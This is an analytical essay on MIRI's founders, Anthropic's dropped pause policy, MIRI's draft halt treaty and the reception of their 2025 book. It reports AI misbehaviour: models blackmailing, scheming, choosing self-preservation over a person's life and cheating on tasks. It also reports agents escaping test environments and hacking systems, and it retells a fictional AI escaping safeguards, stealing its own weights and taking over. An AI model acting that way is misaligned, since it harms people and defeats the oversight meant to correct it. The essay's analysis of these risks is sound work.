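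Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how binding its policy was. The first version already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment had always been conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. After the policy changed, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

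Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy at all, and asked people to remember that he had been "right to call it empty". A LessWrong reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand. Soares's F is on record from 2023, but it was a different criticism, since he would have found the policy inadequate even if Anthropic had followed it fully.

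The change supports the founders' distrust of voluntary promises, which gave way under the competitive pressure Yudkowsky had described in TIME, but it does not show that the policy had no effect. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 to comply with it, and Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with weapons. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Even Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause, thought it was right to abandon an unworkable policy. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

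Anthropic's reasons also come close to the founders' argument for a halt. If it makes no sense for any company to stop alone, only governments can stop them all. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 defence of such policies, had already accepted that a lasting, enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly further, though it described one as unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. Williams and Freund likewise think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation than it has.

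### Do companies select optimists?

The epistemic complaint could be true even if nobody is dishonest. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to apply for a job building it. Suppose a hundred researchers hold estimates of the risk spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and only those below 30% are willing to join a company. Selection alone would make the average estimate inside the company about 15%, compared with 50% in the whole group. Success may then make it harder for those who joined to change their minds. Habryka pointed out that the senior Anthropic employees who had assured him about the pause were each worth at least tens of millions of dollars by 2026.

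The same selection happens at MIRI, because an institute known for expecting disaster attracts people who expect it. Selection can explain why the two groups disagree, but we can't use it to decide which group is right.

Hubinger's essay is some evidence against a crude version of the complaint. He first wrote it for colleagues at Anthropic, and Leike and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan commented on it. So an employee can tell the company that the hardest problems lie ahead, and then publish the warning. This doesn't show how the company would treat someone who concluded that it should stop building AI.

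The best evidence for a bias comes from Karnofsky, who was defending the company. He wrote that under the old policy Anthropic's assessment of risk had felt "subject to distortive pressures". Declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would have triggered requirements that the company could not meet without slowing down drastically. Williams and Freund describe this as an incentive not to make that declaration. The new policy reduces the pressure by attaching fewer consequences to the assessment, but Anthropic still writes most of its own assessments, and outside review is required only in certain circumstances.

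Soares had proposed in 2023 that independent panels of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, should estimate the danger from each company, because every company would say it was being careful enough. He also suggested that companies could pay the public a kind of insurance premium for the risk. Actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and none exist for human extinction, so the panels would face many of the same uncertainties as the companies, though they would have less to gain from a low estimate.

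### Does careful language hide the danger?

In the same 2023 review, Soares objected to the wording of the British government's request. One of its headings was "Responsible Capability Scaling", and he replied that nobody was scaling AI responsibly. Another was about identifying and addressing "emerging risks". To him this suggested that a company would notice a problem, fix it and carry on, which left little room for the conclusion that the whole approach was unsafe and companies had to abandon it.

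Soares dismissed DeepMind's answer as "low-content corporate platitudes" and at first ranked it below Microsoft's. He changed his ranking after Gray, who had read both answers more closely, pointed out that DeepMind mentioned bioweapons while Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes. Soares had wrongly taken DeepMind's bland style as a sign that it was avoiding the subject. Gray also praised OpenAI for stating plainly that its existing alignment methods would not work on superintelligence.

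Bensinger made the complaint much more broadly in a 2026 post on X about what effective altruists had done wrong. He accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a group of people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their fears to protect their influence. He also accused them of applying a double standard by assuming that alignment could be solved unless someone proved otherwise, but that governments could not cooperate unless someone proved they could.

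Alexander replied that these people had been quite open. Karnofsky had put his p(doom) at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and had written that humanity needed to wake up. They did not believe that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, so they had not said so. Alexander also thought that careful language reached people whom MIRI had put off. He supported MIRI's campaign for a pause in principle, but felt like "a chump" for cooperating with an organisation that kept attacking other safety advocates.

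Bensinger conceded that his first post had been sloppy and said he had phrased his opponents' views to bring out their flaws. But he did not think a few frightening quotations were enough to answer his criticism. He wanted to know what overall impression Anthropic gave the public, with the most weight on its most prominent statements. Amodei had given his 25% figure because an interviewer asked for it, and the company's home page had no urgent warning. Amodei had described long-term risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant", although he expected very powerful AI within a few years.

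Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, knew many of the people at Open Philanthropy and thought Bensinger had badly misrepresented them. He thought parts of the criticism were fairer when applied to Anthropic. But he believed that Amodei sincerely put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, a view he considered indefensible. (Amodei's 25% may include other disasters, such as deliberate misuse.) If Shlegeris is right, Amodei uses mild language because he is less worried about misalignment, and the underlying disagreement with him is technical.

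Neither Bensinger nor Alexander counted the companies' statements or measured how many people saw them, so their argument rests on examples. A strong example for Alexander's side, at least for OpenAI, is the essay that Pachocki, its chief scientist, published on the company's website in September 2026. He called for "extreme caution", worried that nobody was prepared for what was coming, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

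## How did the founders' own institute change?

In 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares worked at MIRI, then a small research institute with little experience of politics. After they decided that only governments could prevent disaster, MIRI reorganised around that belief and now puts most of its effort into persuading politicians and the public. It writes of its first two decades that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

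### From research to policy

MIRI had been cutting back its alignment research since late 2020, when its main programme failed. In October 2023 it announced that Malo Bourgon, its long-serving chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Three months later Bourgon published a strategy statement with three objectives: policy, communications and research. MIRI would try to get major governments to reach an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the danger to a wide audience. It would also continue some alignment research and do research to support the other two objectives, though Bourgon expected research to come last of the three.

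Bourgon gave several reasons for the change. GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, so they thought less time was left. The public had also taken the danger more seriously than they expected. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that November, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

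MIRI took time to adopt its new identity. In his *Written statement* to the Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) still introduced it as an institute that studied the technical challenges of making such AI safe. By mid-2024 its communications strategy had the heading "Shut it Down", and MIRI wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced development would prevent disaster.

MIRI has a fallback proposal, which it calls an "off switch". If governments will not stop AI development now, they could at least prepare the laws and technical means to stop it later. This is a much smaller demand than the one in the TIME article, since a government could build an off switch without believing that AI will kill everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic endorsed making a slowdown or temporary pause possible. MIRI welcomed the statement and urged its readers to contact their political representatives.

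The founders also want to use a halt for an unusual purpose, which is to make people smarter, perhaps by "uploading" (copying a human mind onto a computer), and leave alignment to these improved humans. Both think people should not try to align superintelligence at their present level of intelligence. Not everyone at MIRI is as hopeful about this plan. One reader of the strategy statement thought uploading was many decades away. Another feared that an uploaded person, running at enormous speed, could accidentally destroy everyone. If the founders are right about what alignment requires, a halt might have to last for generations.

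### What happened to the researchers

MIRI's staff was largest in 2020. By December 2025 it supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research, and the work it called research had changed. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes the research team's work as technical analysis in support of AI governance.

Some researchers left and others changed topics. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of the institute's tax data, shows Evan Hubinger on the payroll until 2022. He then went to Anthropic. Peter Barnett, a research fellow in 2023, later worked on governance. Two of the institute's mathematical researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, are still listed for 2024. The filings name only officers and the best-paid employees, so they can't show how many researchers left.

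The strategy statement included a dissent from one staff member, who thought research was still what MIRI did best. The dissenter wanted more research on questions regulators would face, such as how to write safety standards based on measurements, and thought technical evidence for government advisers and company decision-makers was more useful than philosophical arguments for the public. MIRI partly followed this advice when it set up a technical governance team in 2024, though it also expanded its public campaign.

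An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. MIRI addressed the general point in its 2024 review, saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Bourgon had argued that such research would probably not have time to produce useful results unless a halt came first. The direct loss of technical work was small, because by 2022 MIRI employed only a small fraction of the field's technical researchers. Its influence on students choosing a career could matter more, but the critic offered no evidence about that.

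### Briefings, papers and daily news

As a charity, MIRI may do only limited lobbying, so it works closely with groups that are freer to lobby. In December 2023 it gave $200,000 to one of them, the Center for AI Policy, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

MIRI's governance team answers governments' requests for comment and briefs officials. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, where it tried to make the code cover misaligned AI. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher spoke to a United Nations scientific advisory board about how countries could verify an AI agreement. In November 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

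The team's early papers dealt with narrower problems than the founders' public warnings. One set out what tests of an AI model can and cannot establish about catastrophic risk, and another surveyed ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement. The team published six more papers in 2026 for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

The communications team had about seven full-time employees in late 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Much of their effort that year went into the founders' book. MIRI had revived its newsletter in April 2024 after almost two years, and in 2026 it began a daily news service, AI StopWatch. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that the service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to the long-term warning. MIRI also asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington, and promises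 to hold the march only if 100,000 people sign up, so that nobody has to fear being one of a handful.

Many supporters welcomed the new strategy but doubted that a research institute could carry it out. One wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge had the right skills. Another asked how confident MIRI was that it could make a difference in policy. MIRI has admitted that it was new to communications and policy, and in 2025 it was looking for people with policy experience. It also reported that several members of Congress had told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, though it did not yet know how far this would lead to action. These are MIRI's own reports of private conversations, so they show that it has gained access to politicians but are weak evidence of its effect on them.

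Others complained that MIRI gave donors too little information to judge its work. A reader of its 2024 review found barely any detail about what it had done that year. A member of the communications team conceded the point, and said that the year had gone into hiring and long projects and that donors could reasonably wait. An employee answered a similar complaint a year later by saying that MIRI tried many unusual things, most of which would fail, and that donors who wanted a measurable product should give it less. The answer was candid, but it left donors to rely largely on their trust in the people at MIRI.

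### The draft agreement

The governance team's most ambitious product is a draft treaty. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compared four futures: a race led by an American national project, light regulation like today's, a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects, and an "Off Switch and Halt". It concluded that all except the halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team then worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on a short treaty for the book's website and developed it into a full international agreement, published in November 2025.

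Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops dangerous development but lets people keep using existing AI. The draft mainly limits computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how capable a system might become.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
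| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI) | Only in declared facilities open to monitoring |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier | Banned |

By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4, so the draft would prohibit repeating work that companies had finished by 2023. The chip limit follows from the training limit, because anyone who stayed below the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But 16 chips fit into two servers, so inspectors would have to cover universities and small firms as well as the leading companies.

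The ban on research is meant to stop better methods from undermining these limits. It would be much harder to enforce, since a researcher can work out a better method without owning a large cluster. The draft also allows members to act against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state never signed. This keeps the most contested part of Yudkowsky's TIME article, but puts it in a legal text with institutions and procedures.

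MIRI presents the draft as a demonstration that a worldwide halt is possible. It answers several questions the TIME article left open, such as how large a cluster must be to fall under the rules. But whether China and the United States would let foreign inspectors monitor their data centres is a political question, and the draft acknowledges that the will to adopt such an agreement does not yet exist.

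### "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. Visitors learn that they have "accepted" that AI is already escaping its makers' control, that companies do not understand how it works and keep breaking their safety promises, and that it will very likely kill everyone. The last term is that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. Visitors can then add their names to reject these terms.

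The site gives evidence for each term. For the loss of control, it cites an OpenAI test in which about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For broken promises, it cites Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The first item under "this will very likely kill everyone" is the 2023 statement by AI scientists and company leaders, who said only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. This is weaker evidence, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could sign the statement.

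In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) supported the idea of a campaign but thought this one would convince few newcomers. Neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and some viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. The film stirred up feelings about human extinction, which hardly anyone favours, without explaining why AI would cause it, so viewers would have to visit the website to find the argument.

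Two other users defended the film. One argued that people who like intellectual arguments already had plenty of material, and that many others respond better when the emotional appeal comes first. The other thought any advertising was better than none, because silence suggests that few people care. Bourgon said the campaign was meant to let people "see what they're being signed up for, and say no", which is a different aim from explaining how superintelligence would kill them. The objection still matters, because Yudkowsky's TIME article left out that explanation too. The number of signatures will not settle the argument, since people who were already worried can also sign.

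### Who pays for it

MIRI funded its change of direction largely with money it had received earlier. The table uses tax data collected by ProPublica, and its pay figures exclude benefits.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5m | $6.1m | $8.6m | $147,697 | $128,290 |
| 2020 | $7.6m | $7.7m | $9.6m | $149,829 | $129,935 |
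| 2021 | $25.8m | $6.8m | $29.6m | $166,490 | $129,916 |
| 2022 | $1.6m | $5.3m | $23.8m | $188,233 | $166,575 |
| 2023 | $1.2m | $6.9m | $19.7m | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $0.6m | $6.5m | $15.2m | $599,970 | $236,614 |

From 2022 to 2024, contributions covered only about 18% of MIRI's spending. MIRI could live off its reserves because of the gifts it received in 2021, and it ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. It employed 28 people at some point during 2024.

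By December 2025 MIRI needed money again. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year, planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, and wanted two years' spending in reserve. It set a fundraising target of $6 million but raised $3.4 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Roughly 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million of this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching money.

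MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as all the fundraiser's individual donors combined, so MIRI still depends heavily on a few rich people. Moskovitz has also funded much of the field that MIRI criticises.

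Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, the year MIRI changed course. In 2024 he earned about two and a half times as much as Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and slightly more than MIRI received in contributions. One critic argued that Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their livelihoods if they announced that the risk was low. Others replied that such salaries are modest for the AI industry. The comparison is fair for researchers whom an AI company would hire, but it does not remove the incentive the critic described.

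A commenter suggested that a donor had wanted to make Yudkowsky rich enough to change his mind in public without worrying about his income. Yudkowsky explained that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, which as he understood it was partly meant to give him savings to fall back on. The gift makes him less dependent on his salary, but it does not explain why the salary rose.

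Both founders draw regular salaries and hold offices in an established organisation, Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair of the board, so in Weber's terms they are not unpaid outsiders like Amos. But they hold no post in the companies they attack, and their institute depends on large, irregular gifts, which Weber considered a normal way to support a charismatic leader.

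## What did the 2025 book argue, and how was it judged?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* on 16 September 2025. They wrote it for people who had never followed the debate inside AI safety. The book makes nearly the same case as "AGI Ruin", but uses parables and everyday comparisons instead of the 43 points, and a long online supplement answers objections. Several reviewers who already feared superintelligence recommended the book to newcomers but complained that it proves less than its title claims.

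### The argument in outline

The title leaves out some conditions. The full claim, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reach this conclusion in four steps:

1. Companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody knows in detail how the systems work.
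2. Training makes a system pursue goals, but does not let its makers choose what those goals are.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would have no reason to keep people alive, and would win any conflict with them.
4. Its makers would have to get its goals right on the first try, and they don't know how.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an "easy call" to say what happens if somebody builds superintelligence soon, but much harder to predict the route or the date. They give no date for its arrival, and write that they don't even know "whether we have ten years left".

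*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, identifies two more premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly, without long-term goals of its own. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for clearer warning signs. The reviewer had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years, agreed with about half of his case, and found it maddening to reconstruct the missing steps.

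### Grown, not crafted

The first step in the book's argument is the least controversial. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security website Lawfare, that an engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at an AI's 500 billion numbers and see how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

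Critics disagree about what follows from this. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier points out that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people would write its code by hand. He argued then that its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If that argument is right, AI would be dangerous however people made it, and growing it adds little to the danger. Collier also thinks growing AI could make it safer, because today's systems learn from human writing and pick up human values and ways of thinking.

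A conclusion can be true even if its defenders change their reasons for it. But Collier's history suggests that the founders' confidence did not come from facts about current AI, so those facts may do little to justify it.

### Does training produce goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in a sense that doesn't require feelings. They say Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win because it protects its queen and sets traps. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want, because training rewards behavior that works, and persistently pursuing a goal usually works.

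Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never establishes this. When the newsletter reposted the review, its author added a note about an Anthropic experiment that seemed to weaken the objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts. When they told the models that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When they said that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the models gave one only 3% of the time. The models apparently graded to prevent punishment rather than to do the task they had been given. That is some evidence of goals nobody asked for, although sparing others from punishment is a fairly humane goal.

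The Argument's reviewer thought most of the intelligent disagreement with the founders was about whether useful AI needs long-term goals. Perhaps people could build a much better ChatGPT that helped cure cancer but had no aims of its own. Even if this is possible, companies also want AI employees that can plan, act and recover from mistakes on their own, and they are spending billions of dollars to get them.

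### Ice cream and the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not determine what an AI wants, and they return to the comparison with human evolution from "AGI Ruin". Their new example is ice cream, which people crave although it did not exist when natural selection was shaping their tastes. Mowshowitz restates the point more abstractly, saying that training a system to do X gives it a bundle of drives that together produce X in the training environment. If the environment changes and one of those drives no longer leads to X, the system will still follow the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to differ from ours.

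The best technical objection comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that critics accuse them of putting the world at risk through their work. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns during life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They conclude that gradient descent is less like evolution than like a person's upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too.

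This weakens the claim that the results of training are nearly impossible to predict, but the worry remains because even very precise adjustments respond only to situations that come up in training. The lending example also partly undercuts Barnett and colleagues' argument. Christian Europe condemned charging interest for centuries, then largely accepted it as commerce grew. Values learned in one environment changed in another, which is what the founders expect of AI.

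### Evidence from existing AI

Barnett and colleagues' broader complaint is that the book contains almost no evidence. The chapter on how AI gets its goals includes an 800-word conversation between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but practically no experiments. They found the nearest thing to an empirical case in the online supplement, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives":

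- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and scheming
- several models choosing, in an invented scenario, to let a person die to preserve themselves
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks
- xAI's Grok praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this looks human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and even Hitler was human. Collier makes a similar point about "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage. She says it behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which she finds quite comprehensible, and notes that later chatbots with hundreds of millions of users rarely behave that way.

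One reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing, because an ordinary person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster for everyone else, given that people have different and often selfish preferences. The objection to the word "alien" succeeds but leaves most of the danger in place. It still matters for the founders' estimate of the odds, because a system with roughly human values might care at least somewhat about keeping people alive.

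Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, since companies train a chatbot until it says friendly things. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what people are like, and nobody has comparable experience of minds much smarter than our own.

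### The story of Sable

Three of the book's chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable. It gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of the numbers that make up its own network, and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of kinds of rare cancer, so that people turn to AI for cures. After improving itself into a superintelligence, Sable invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

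Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to illustrate their view that something much smarter than people would have many ways to win, some of which nobody has thought of. They do not predict that events will follow this course. They compare a war between humanity and superintelligence to one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army.

The Argument's reviewer thought this was the book's strongest point, but preferred to illustrate it with a comparison to children. A five-year-old does not realise that parents can text each other, or that a pool of superglue on the floor and glue on the child's hands will reveal what happened. Adults' plans to trap a superintelligence might be just as feeble. The reviewer also doubted that companies would carry out a good containment plan even if somebody came up with one.

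Kraus is less convinced, because intelligence is not the same as power. Each barrier Sable gets past is also a place where people could stop it. Companies could protect their models better, laboratories could improve their security, and fast, cheap AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes. By then there might also be billions of other capable AI systems opposed to a takeover by one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that nobody would know how to keep those systems on humanity's side either, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out.

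Kraus's precautions would probably help most against AI that is only slightly more capable than people, whereas the cavalry comparison is about AI that is far more capable. The precautions' value therefore depends on how long AI stays only slightly more capable and how people use that time.

### Only one try

The fourth and most important step, also familiar from "AGI Ruin", is that engineers can test their ideas only "before", while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work "after", when it is strong enough. The chapter "A Cursed Problem" compares alignment to three difficult kinds of engineering. A space probe may reveal a fault only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run out of control faster than people can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for unusual cases, and with superintelligence the attacker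 could be the system itself.

Kraus thinks such comparisons are informative but can mislead, and that other comparisons support the opposite conclusion. For example, nuclear weapons developed out of lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

Barnett and colleagues question the sharp line between before and after. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful to switch off like a machine, but it can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to spend time in a similar middle position, where people can notice and correct problems. They think language models became far more controllable in this ordinary way from GPT-1 to GPT-5, without anyone finding a "solution" to alignment.

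In the supplement, the authors respond to the idea that AI might improve slowly. They write that if people tried to enslave baby dragons, it would not much matter how quickly the dragons grew, because the adults would still roast them. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make them safer.

Collier complains that the book devotes only two sentences, in its introduction, to a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, a premise she considers essential. She notes that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, though it has spent years there. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a rapid jump.

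He is partly right. Even if AI improves gradually, some generation will be the first that could defeat humanity, and its makers can't test beforehand how it will behave once it has that power. But if that generation is only slightly more capable than the last, what people learned from the last one is more likely to apply. Gradual progress therefore makes it harder to argue that failure is nearly certain, even if a serious risk remains. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research concludes that there will be many chances to reduce the danger on the way to superintelligence, and that most safety work should concentrate on using them.

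### The companies' plans

Yudkowsky and Soares devote two chapters to arguing that no company's existing plan will work. They say the people who describe these plans sound like "the alchemists of old" explaining how to turn lead into gold, not like engineers who respect a problem. Collier replies that the optimists do respect the problem but expect AI to change more gradually. She adds that the comparison is unfair to alchemists, whose writings were painfully specific about their procedures.

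The plan that gets the most attention is to have AI do the alignment research, an approach Leike took from OpenAI to Anthropic. The founders agree that AI could help people understand what happens inside a network, but write that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it. They think an AI able to invent a solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. In their supplement, they go further and write that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

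Kraus calls this last claim rather bold. It seems too strong as a general rule, since researchers can sometimes show that a proposal is wrong, as Soares himself tried to do in 2022. The claim is more plausible for a proposal that passes every available test and would fail only in a superintelligence. Kraus concludes that it is hard to rule out an AI clever enough to contribute useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone.

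The book also discusses MIRI's own part in the race. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they regard some of the institute's effects "with ambivalence or regret", and mention that it helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first major funder. So when Scott Alexander asked MIRI in 2026 to start by admitting its contribution, the two had already partly done so. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to them, thinks they could fairly say that their early efforts had "backfired spectacularly".

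### A limit of eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty that would shut down all research and development that could lead to superintelligence. Governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. According to Collier, the treaty would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. MIRI's draft agreement, published two months after the book, set the threshold roughly twice as high.

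Eight chips fit in a single server, so the limit makes sense only if a small amount of hardware could be very dangerous. Collier traces the limit to the founders' belief that a shortage of chips would hardly hold back an AI able to improve its own code. Someone who expects progress to keep depending on huge clusters could support strict controls on those clusters and still see no reason to monitor a university with two servers.

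Other readers supported stopping without accepting the founders' certainty. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" in the title, but still considers building superintelligence under present conditions highly unwise. The Argument's reviewer thought no democratic society should allow companies to attempt it, but was not optimistic about a ban before there was proof that superintelligence was close and uncontrollable. The review uses the example of an aircraft to explain Yudkowsky's attitude to waiting. If it has an even chance of crashing, you ground it before the engineers run their tests.

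### Sales, endorsements and Congress

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025), and appeared on lists of the year's best books from Audible and The New Yorker. MIRI gave no sales figure, but said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned and that interviews with the authors had received millions of views. According to MIRI, translations were on sale in seven languages by June 2026, with German and Mandarin editions expected later that year.

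The book's unusually varied endorsers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. MIRI's newsletter also named the musician Grimes. In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a member of the US House of Representatives, held up a copy of the book in Congress.

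Such a list shows that the warning had reached people who agree on little else. It is weaker evidence that they accept the argument, since people can endorse a book they think others should read without being convinced by it. Collier reports that Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers, although they were much less certain than its authors. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a deserved wake-up call but a chore to read.

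### The first year after publication

On 16 September 2026 the founders and Duncan Sabien marked the anniversary with an essay, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), and gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The essay mostly covers the year's events involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They write that by March Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation state, that agents began to escape from their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, and that these agents hacked other companies in July. According to the essay, OpenAI admitted to part of what had happened only at the end of July.

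Other sources support the main facts. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison blogged about OpenAI's "accidental cyberattacks" and reported that its agents had been communicating through public wikis. Reuters (December 2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some of the essay's language goes beyond these facts, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's phrase about secret AI "civilizations". The founders don't need the phrase, because agents that coordinate to cheat on their tasks and obtain internet access are alarming enough.

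Soares thinks the year has borne out the warning. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), published the day before the anniversary, he argues that these events are not science fiction and that people must act on them at once. The escapes resemble the opening of Sable's story, including how slowly people notice. They also fit the critics' expectations, because the agents were far too weak to defeat humanity, so people survived the failure and could learn from it. Barnett and colleagues had also called cheating on tasks one of the most plausible dangers, because existing systems already did it.

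Kraus had objected that the book shows society sleepwalking into superintelligence. In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations. In the real world, by late 2026, the chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, as MIRI noted that autumn, and the European Union had rules for the most capable models. Kraus was therefore right that people would react, but no government had stopped the race, so the founders could still say that people hadn't reacted enough.

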